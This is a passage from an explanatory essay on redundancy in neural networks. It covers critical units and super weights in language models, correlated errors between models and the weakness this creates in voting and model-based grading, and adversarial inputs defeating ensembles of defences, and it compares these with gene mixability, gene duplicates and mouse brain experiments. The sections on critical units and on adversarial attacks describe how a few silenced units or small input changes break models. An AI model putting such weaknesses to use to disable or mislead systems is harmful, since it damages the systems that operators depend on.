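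One of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, does have critical parts. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, raised its perplexity from 12 to 401 by silencing 11 units. They looked for the smallest set of units whose loss would increase perplexity at least tenfold, and found such a set in each of the 21 models they tested. The sets contained 3 to 45 units, mostly in the last step of MLP layers near the beginning or end of the network. Three units were enough in a model with 72 billion parameters. Silencing up to 1,000 randomly chosen units raised the perplexity of three models of about this size only gradually.

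For two small models with four critical units each, Qin and colleagues tested every combination.

| Critical units silenced | Perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The results from Qin and colleagues suggest that the four units act as backups for one another. Any one of them is enough to prevent the collapse, and losing all four together does far more damage than the sum of the separate losses. Qin and colleagues instead describe the units as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but such a circuit would fail when it lost any one unit. These models do have redundancy at their critical point, but it is limited to these four units.

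That is good protection against independent random losses, but an attacker who knows the units only has to silence four.

Dividing a model into many small sub-networks does not necessarily remove its critical parts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, traced the failure to one weight in each of those three experts. Although the experts are separate, they all read from and write to the same running sum.

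Three other mixture-of-experts models in Wesel's small experiment still wrote coherent text after he removed their suspected super weights. He suggested, but did not test, that training which spreads work evenly among the experts prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen's training allows more specialisation. Unusually large activations remained after the removals, so these models may have critical weights that his search missed.

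### Protecting or avoiding critical parts

A critical part violates the conspiracy calculation's assumption that the groups have no members in common. Like the shared getaway driver, it limits the reliability of the whole network, no matter how many groups there are.

Protecting a few known parts can take few extra resources. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in each model they examined. When they compressed models by rounding their numerical values, keeping the super weights and massive activations accurate made a simple rounding method competitive with more elaborate ones.

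A change in design may prevent the dependence from arising. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had its own adjustable constants, so the heads did not need to create a constant through the running sum. The model predicted text as well as an ordinary one and developed no massive activations. This design replaces one shared constant with many separate ones, but the experiment did not test whether the new model tolerated lost parts any better. Sun and colleagues also cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

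Critical weights are harder to change once a model has been trained. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in a finished OLMo-1B model, choosing between 100 and 8,192 of them. The model's accuracy on science questions fell from about 61 per cent to around 25, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64 per cent, although they tried this only once. Most of the large weights they trained cannot have been super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense, since there are so few of those. The result suggests that a model's largest weights are co-adapted with the rest, so changing them alone does harm.

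### Models that make the same mistakes

A user can guard against one model's failures by asking several models and taking a vote. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Suppose ten models answer a question with four options, and four of them are right. If the six wrong votes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the right answer wins with four votes to two for each of the others. If all six wrong models choose the same option, that option wins six to four.

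Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the experiments on limited training text.) They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

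When two models in the larger collection both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the smaller collection, which had fewer options per question, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair in the larger collection and for 97.5 per cent of pairs in the smaller one. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

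These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which also affects the result of a vote. Some matching errors may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked as a mistake.

### How much variety helps

Using models from different companies and with different architectures reduces the agreement, but not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues estimated the effect of each characteristic while accounting for the others. In the larger collection, two models of average accuracy that differed in both company and architecture chose the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6, so changing both lowers agreement from about 54 to 40 per cent, which is still three times the chance level.

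Accuracy had a larger effect in the smaller collection. Agreement rose by 13.5 points when both models were more accurate than average by one standard deviation, a typical difference between models, while a shared company added only 2.2 points. The best models therefore make the most similar errors, and choosing weaker models for variety means accepting more errors from each. The analysis did not include training data, so it cannot show how much models trained on really different data would help.

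The same researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 applicants suited 30 jobs, and compared the ratings with human ratings. The correlation between the errors of two average models from different companies was about 0.65. By the variance formula, averaging ten such models would remove only 31 per cent of the error variance, while averaging ten independent models would remove 90 per cent. The 0.65 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any difference from the human rating as an error. If the human rating is wrong, all the models appear to make the same mistake.

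The formula can also be used to calculate how much worse individual models can be before variety stops helping. Suppose that a more varied group of ten models has an error correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.65. If each model is as good as before, the variance of the average falls from 0.685 to 0.55 times that of one model. The varied group remains better as long as its members' individual error variance rises by less than about 25 per cent. The same limit applies to training that rewards networks for disagreeing. In the image experiments described earlier, ensembles of different designs had no special advantage over ensembles of one good design trained repeatedly.

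Shared judgements also reduce the value of having several chances. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, roughly as many as with five or six independent firms. Some of this overlap may be correct, because good judges should all reject an unsuitable applicant.

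If one model checks another's work, shared errors can go unnoticed. When the researchers graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. This method therefore overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked them wrong on questions that they had answered correctly and the grader had not.

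### Inputs altered to mislead

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. An alteration that misleads one network often misleads others, probably because networks trained on similar data learn to use many of the same features. For example, if several networks recognise a 7 mainly by its top bar, the same change to the bar can mislead all of them.

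Redundancy protects a network less against an attacker who alters its input than against one who removes its parts and has to disable each group separately. The members of an ensemble receive the same input, so one alteration can affect all of them. The probability argument for redundancy also assumes that each group has a fixed chance of failing. An attacker who knows the groups can search for inputs on which they fail together, however rare these are in ordinary use.

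*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. It examined two systems whose parts were designed to make up for one another's weaknesses, and a combination of three independently developed detectors of altered images. The designers of one system had reported that it distinguished altered images from ordinary ones with 99.74 per cent accuracy, but in their test the attacker did not know about the defence. In the 2017 study, the attacker knew about the defences and defeated all three combinations with small alterations to handwritten digits and photographs. Misleading the three detectors together took hardly more alteration than misleading the strongest one alone.

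They also found that the same altered inputs could defeat several defences, which may explain why combining the defences helped so little. If the defences had unrelated weaknesses, defeating all of them at once should have required a noticeably larger alteration.

A later proposal, *ATHENA* (2020), used many more defences and made them more varied. Each member is a classifier trained on images transformed in its own way, and the ensemble combines their answers, for example by a vote. How well each transformation worked depended on the type of attack, and it was hard to find two or three that worked against every type. *ATHENA* argued that a larger and more varied set could fill the gaps. The members' different weaknesses under existing attacks are promising, but the systems that He and colleagues defeated had also performed well until an attacker targeted the whole combination. A large ensemble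 also has to transform and classify every input once for each member, so adding members increases the computation even if they share the same weakness.

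## The comparison with genes, organisms and brains

Living things also keep working when their parts fail or change. One theory about genes, which holds that sexual reproduction favours genes that work well in many combinations, played a part in the history of dropout. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) describes dropout as a method that Hinton and colleagues designed by analogy with this theory. By Hinton's account, however, a visit to his bank gave him the idea for dropout about four years before the theory was published, and a talk on sex only brought him back to the idea.

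### Gene variants that combine well

A gene can come in several variants, called alleles. An individual's genotype is the combination of variants it carries, and its fitness is its ability to survive and reproduce. Asexual offspring inherit their parent's whole genotype, while sexual offspring inherit a mixture of two parents' variants. Recombination here means any such mixing.

Recombination breaks up successful combinations as well as unsuccessful ones, which biologists have long seen as a problem to explain. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, took a different approach and measured how well each variant does across different combinations. The mixability of a variant is the average fitness of all the genotypes that carry it. If there are L genes with n variants each, a given variant belongs to nᴸ⁻¹ genotypes, and its mixability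 is

μ = (1/nᴸ⁻¹) Σ w,

where the sum adds up the fitness w of each of those genotypes.

The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* gives an example with two genes, A and B, each with three variants. The table shows the fitness of the nine genotypes.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The fittest genotypes are A1B1 and A2B2, but A1 has low fitness with B2, and A2 has low fitness with B1. A1 and A2 each have a mixability of 4, lower than A3's 4.67.

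Suppose all nine genotypes start equally common and each multiplies in proportion to its fitness. Without sex, A1B1 and A2B2 make up 90 per cent of the population after ten generations, and only 10 per cent carry A3. If the variants are completely reshuffled every generation, 85 per cent carry A3, but average fitness is lower, at 5.4 against 6.9 without sex. The simulations described in *Why Sex?* show the same trade-off, in which sex raises mixability more than asexual reproduction does but raises fitness less.

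The good mixer doesn't always win, though. Suppose A1 and B1 each start at 39 per cent, A2 and B2 at 28, and A3 and B3 at 33. A1 is then paired with B1, its best partner, often enough for A1B1 to take over, even with complete reshuffling. *Sex as an Algorithm* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016) points out that the original definition of mixability counts every genotype equally, whereas selection gives more weight to common ones. Sex therefore favours good mixers only as long as their partners remain varied.

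Livnat and Papadimitriou also describe an exact mathematical link between sexual evolution and the multiplicative weights update algorithm, a learning method that gradually shifts towards the options that have done best so far. When fitness differences are small, each generation multiplies a variant's frequency by a factor that increases with its average success in the current population, which is the same calculation the algorithm performs. This algorithm is a different method from dropout.

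In *Sex, mixability, and modularity* (2010), Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues went further and argued that sex is the reason genes make separate contributions to fitness at all. Sex shuffles genes, and a genome would rarely survive this if every part depended on every other part. As in the conspiracy argument, a genome made of fairly self-contained pieces would survive much more often.

### Judging a variant from a few combinations

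A real population contains only a tiny fraction of the possible genotypes, so a variant may do well in the combinations that exist and badly in the rest. Vasylenko and colleagues tested whether selection can still favor the variant with higher mixability.

The simulated organisms had 16 genes with two variants each, which gives 65,536 possible genotypes. Each genotype received a random probability of survival, usually around 0.7. The researchers then rescaled these probabilities so that one variant of the first gene had about 1.011 times the mixability of the other. For example, carriers of the more mixable variant might survive 70.4 per cent of the time on average, and carriers of the other 69.6 per cent. In each trial, randomly chosen parents produced offspring with shuffled genes until 2,000 offspring had survived.

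The better variant spread more in 58 per cent of trials, although only 4.3 per cent of the possible genotypes had appeared. The 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 67 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger differences were much easier to detect. At a ratio of 1.111, the interval was 96 to 100 per cent.

A rough calculation explains these figures. With a ratio of 1.011, the better variant should make up about 50.3 per cent of the survivors. Among 2,000 survivors, chance typically moves this share up or down by 1.1 percentage points, so the better variant should come out ahead about 60 per cent of the time. With a ratio of 1.111, it should come out ahead 99 per cent of the time. At the smaller ratio, the population would need about 87,000 survivors for the better variant to come out ahead 95 per cent of the time.

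This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible genotypes, just as a random opinion poll of 2,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that the effect grows stronger with more genes, but in their simulations with a fixed population, the success rate stayed about the same as the number of possible genotypes grew, while the fraction tested fell.

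Sex matters because it provides the random sample. In another simulation, with 12 genes, the population began with just two genotypes that differed in every gene. Without sex, selection could only favour one whole genotype over the other, however many individuals carried them. At a ratio of 1.047, selection favoured the better variant in 56 per cent of trials without sex and 82 per cent with free recombination. A larger population improved the result only with sex. But two genotypes are an extreme starting point, and selection would have more to act on in an asexual population with many genotypes.

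These simulations covered one generation, or two in the comparison of sexual and asexual organisms with paired genes, and involved no new mutations. The rescaling multiplied the fitness of all the better variant's genotypes by the same factor, so that variant had a small general advantage, partly hidden by random differences between combinations. The results show that selection can favor a variant with such an advantage based on a small sample, but not how often real genes have one.

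### Other explanations of sex

Biologists have not agreed on why sex is so common, and mixability is one proposal among many. *Disentangling the Benefits of Sex* (Roze, 2012) lists several disadvantages of sex that any explanation has to account for. In many species, males contribute only their genes to the next generation, so females that reproduce without sex and have only daughters can multiply twice as fast. Sex also breaks up gene combinations that have already proved successful, and finding a mate takes time and can be dangerous.

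*Predicting the Evolution of Sex on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (2009) names four prominent theories:

- The Hill–Robertson effect is the interference between selection on different genes, as when a beneficial variant is stuck in the same genotype as harmful ones. Recombination can separate them.
- Muller's ratchet is the gradual build-up of harmful mutations in asexual lines, which can't recreate a genotype without them once it is lost.
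- The Red Queen hypothesis holds that parasites adapt to common genotypes, which gives an advantage to parents whose offspring are different.
- The mutational deterministic hypothesis assumes that harmful mutations do disproportionate damage when they occur together. Sex brings many of them together in a few individuals, whose deaths remove them from the population.

All four theories say that recombination helps by breaking up unfavourable associations between variants. Mixability theory adds that it changes which variants selection favours.

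Experiments support the idea that sex can speed up adaptation. Parée and Teotónio's *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination* reports that the benefit is clearest in harsh, new environments. In one yeast experiment, sex made no difference at a comfortable 30°C but improved adaptation at 37°C. Results in favourable environments are mixed, and in one study sex reduced fitness.

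Roze describes an experiment in which Becks and Agrawal examined how this happens. They used rotifers, microscopic animals that can reproduce with or without sex. They moved ten populations to water with different food and salinity and left ten others where they were. The tendency to reproduce sexually fell steadily in the populations that stayed. It rose in the moved populations as they adapted, then levelled off and declined.

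This looks like the concession in the conspiracy passage that a large, well-rehearsed group does well as long as conditions don't change. But the experiment points to a mechanism other than mixability. Sexually produced rotifers had lower average fitness than asexually produced ones, and their fitness varied more. In the new environment, the best of them were fitter than the best asexual offspring, and selection could spread their genes. Sex helped by producing a few exceptional individuals, whereas the conspiracy argument is about parts that work with almost any other parts.

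The outside biologists quoted in *Why Sex?* welcomed mixability as a new approach. Stephen Stearns said the crucial next step was to test it against genetic data, and Sean Rice thought it was probably only part of a more complex picture. Livnat acknowledged that it doesn't explain how sex survives in the short term despite its disadvantages. *Sex* (Vasylenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) also assumes that sex exists and examines only its consequences.

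### How closely dropout resembles sex

In both dropout and sexual reproduction, a part has to prove itself in random company. The two processes differ in most other respects.

| | Sexual reproduction | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Part under test | A gene variant | A unit |
| How its company changes | Other variants replace its partners | Some of its partners are missing |
| Effect of success or failure | The variant becomes more or less common | Training changes the unit's weights |
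| Where the combinations exist | In separate individuals | In overlapping parts of one network |
| What works in the end | One combination in each individual | All the units together |

A system can tolerate having its parts replaced and still fail when one is missing. Suppose an organism needs all of its genes, but any variant of each gene will do. The variants then mix perfectly, yet losing any gene is fatal. Mixability therefore describes how well a gene works with different variants of other genes, which doesn't directly show how well it works when those genes are missing. In this respect, Hinton's bank was closer to sexual reproduction than to dropout, because it replaced its tellers with other tellers instead of leaving their windows empty.

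At first, sexual reproduction breaks up groups of genes in the same mathematical way that dropout breaks up groups of units. Suppose two parents differ in every gene, and each gene is equally likely to come from either parent. A group of five variants from one parent then has the same chance of reaching an offspring intact as five units have of all surviving 50 per cent dropout, and a group of fifty has almost no chance.

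However, recombination stops breaking up a group once the whole population carries it. If both parents have the same fifty variants, every child inherits all fifty, however closely they depend on one another. This is why A1B1 could take over in the example once it was common enough, and why sexual species can have bodies full of parts that can't work without each other, such as a heart and lungs. Dropout keeps breaking up the same groups until training ends, so it puts more lasting pressure against large groups.

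The analogy also combines two kinds of generalisation, one to new combinations of parts and the other to new data. In Vasylenko and colleagues' simulations, selection estimates how well a variant will do in untested combinations of existing variants, while the fitness of each genotype stays fixed. The closest counterpart in dropout is a thinned network that was never sampled in training. Overfitting, however, concerns performance on unfamiliar data. A unit could work in every thinned network and still respond to an accidental pattern in the training images. Similarly, Morcos and colleagues' networks withstood missing units after memorising random labels.

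Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that a mixable variant is like a simple hypothesis, which is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The conjecture is reasonable, but their simulations don't test it.

Another difference comes from work on why genetic algorithms often disappoint. These algorithms search for a good solution by recombining candidate solutions, but simpler methods without recombination often seem to do better. Livnat and Papadimitriou suggest that sex is better at producing a good population than an outstanding individual. Dropout improves only one network, so it can't benefit from a good population in the same way. Its final network approximates an average of the thinned networks, whereas no organism is an average of the genotypes its parents could have produced.

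### Copies, degeneracy and distributed robustness

The two kidneys are nearly copies of each other, and most people can live with one. Organisms can also tolerate losses without having copies of the lost parts, because structurally different parts can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy. For example, the body can get glucose from food, release it from stores in the liver or make it from other substances. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is found at every level of biology, from the genetic code to whole populations.

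Degenerate parts are less likely than copies to all fail from the same cause. A poison that blocks one enzyme also blocks an identical enzyme made from a second copy of its gene, but a chemical route using different enzymes may still work. Degenerate parts often also have other jobs, so they can be useful even when nothing has failed.

In 2005, Andreas Wagner contrasted redundant genes with what he called distributed robustness, in which many different parts contribute to a result and the system withstands the loss of one even though no other part duplicates it. For instance, if a cell loses one reaction, the flow of chemicals through many other reactions may shift until the cell again makes what it needs. Wagner argued that distributed robustness is at least as important as redundant genes in protecting organisms from mutations.

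Neural networks have rough counterparts of copies, degeneracy and distributed robustness. Identical detectors of the top bar of a 7 are copies. Detectors of the bar, the corner and the width of the figure are degenerate, because each can help identify a 7 in its own way. A residual network that loses a block and still classifies its images correctly is closer to distributed robustness, because the other blocks may not have done the same job as the lost one. The conspiracy argument best fits degenerate groups. Distributed robustness doesn't require separate groups, and the parts may interact closely.

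Experiments that delete genes can help separate these explanations. In 2003, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues compared yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Losing a gene with a duplicate was less likely to do serious harm than losing a gene without one. Protection was also more common when the duplicates were more alike. They estimated that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

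The relationship with similarity is good evidence that some duplicates stand in for each other. But if duplicates explain only about the estimated minimum share of harmless deletions, most of these deletions need another explanation. Other chemical routes may compensate for the loss, or the yeast may not need the gene under laboratory conditions. The comparison between genes with and without duplicates also has a weakness, because the genes that acquired lasting duplicates may have been less important to begin with.

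### Why exact duplicates tend to disappear

Exact duplicates rarely last if they serve only as backups. Suppose an organism needs at least one working copy of a gene, and mutation disables each copy once in 100,000 births. Among a million offspring of parents with one copy, about ten have no working copy and die. Among a million offspring of parents with two copies, about 20 lose one copy but survive with the other, and almost none lose both.

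The duplicate saves ten lives per million, but mutation disables one of the two copies in 20 offspring per million. Out of a million offspring, 999,990 in the one-copy group therefore inherit a working copy, while only 999,980 in the two-copy group inherit two. The duplicates slowly disappear even if carrying them does no harm. In a small population, chance also has a far larger effect than a benefit of one in 100,000.

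Duplicate genes last longer if they do more than serve as backups. Two copies can make more of a useful protein than one, or each can take over part of the original gene's function. One copy can also acquire a new function. Copies that specialise usually become less able to replace each other, although their functions may still overlap enough to give some protection if one fails.

Dropout creates much stronger pressure for redundancy because it often removes each hidden unit from half of the training cases, whereas the gene in the example fails once in 100,000 births. Copies can therefore be worth having in a network trained with dropout even if similar copies would disappear from a genome.

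### Two halves of the mouse premotor cortex

In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues directly tested redundancy in the brains of living mice. They studied the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements and has a left and a right half. The mice had to remember briefly whether to lick left or right, and activity in this region during the delay indicated which movement was coming. The researchers used light to temporarily silence one half during the delay.

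When the silencing ended, the silenced side quickly returned to the activity that matched the planned movement. This activity did not return when the researchers silenced both sides, so the intact side had evidently helped to restore it. Each side could maintain its preparatory activity after the researchers cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. The two sides could therefore work independently, but recovery after silencing depended on a link between them.

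This is closer to von Neumann's connected copies than to ten conspiracies that never meet. Separate groups could have preserved the plan on the intact side, but the silenced side needed information from outside to recover it. The connection could also let a disturbed side spread its errors to the other. In 2021, Chen and colleagues recorded both sides at once and found that the organisation varied from mouse to mouse. Activity withstood a disturbance of one side only if the other side could keep its own activity steady. The two sides normally coordinated, but they could also limit the influence of corrupted signals.

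These experiments are good evidence that two coupled modules can protect a short-term memory. They don't show that many small modules would do better than two large ones, since each half of the premotor cortex contains many neurons. The silencing was also temporary, whereas a permanent injury would leave nothing to restore on the damaged side, and the animal would have to rely on what remained.

### Repair, growth, energy and evolutionary history

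The case for dropout rests on measurements of artificial networks, so it would be just as strong if the mixability theory turned out to be wrong. The theory was useful as a source of ideas. The gene deletions and the mouse experiments are evidence about particular kinds of redundancy in living things. They can suggest what to look for in a network, but not how much redundancy it needs, because organisms acquire and use redundancy differently, and maintaining it takes different resources.

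Repair is one reason redundancy can protect an organism for longer than it protects a trained network. Suppose a system needs only one of its two parts, and each working part has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day. Without repair, both parts will have failed after about 150 days on average. If a broken part takes about a day to repair, the average time until both are broken at once rises to about 5,000 days. Cells repair damaged DNA, and many tissues replace lost cells, so a little redundancy can last an organism a long time. A lost unit in a trained network normally stays lost unless somebody restores or retrains it. The remaining units can compensate, but the network then has less reserve for the next failure.

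An organism also has to grow from a single cell and stay alive at every stage. Its genes provide rules for growth instead of a separate instruction for every cell. The same rules can produce many similar cells, so some redundancy may be a by-product of growth. In most artificial networks, the designer fixes the number of units and their possible connections before training begins, and the network doesn't have to do anything useful until training ends.

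An organism uses energy to maintain redundant tissue. The human brain, for example, makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Natural selection therefore tends to remove spare tissue that doesn't help the organism survive or reproduce, and a backup that has persisted despite using a lot of energy probably has some other use or protects against a fairly common failure. Spare units in an artificial network use computing time and electricity too, but ordinary training doesn't take this into account. Finding redundant units in a trained network is therefore weaker evidence that they are useful than finding an energy-intensive backup in an animal.

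Organisms also inherit their structure from ancestors that survived injuries, infections and changes of climate over millions of years. Some of their robustness may have evolved for a purpose that no longer matters, and some of their weaknesses may remain because evolution has to modify what already exists. A network usually starts from random weights and learns from a limited set of examples, so it has been exposed only to the perturbations in its training. If those didn't include missing units or changing data, we have no long record of survival from which to infer that it can handle them.
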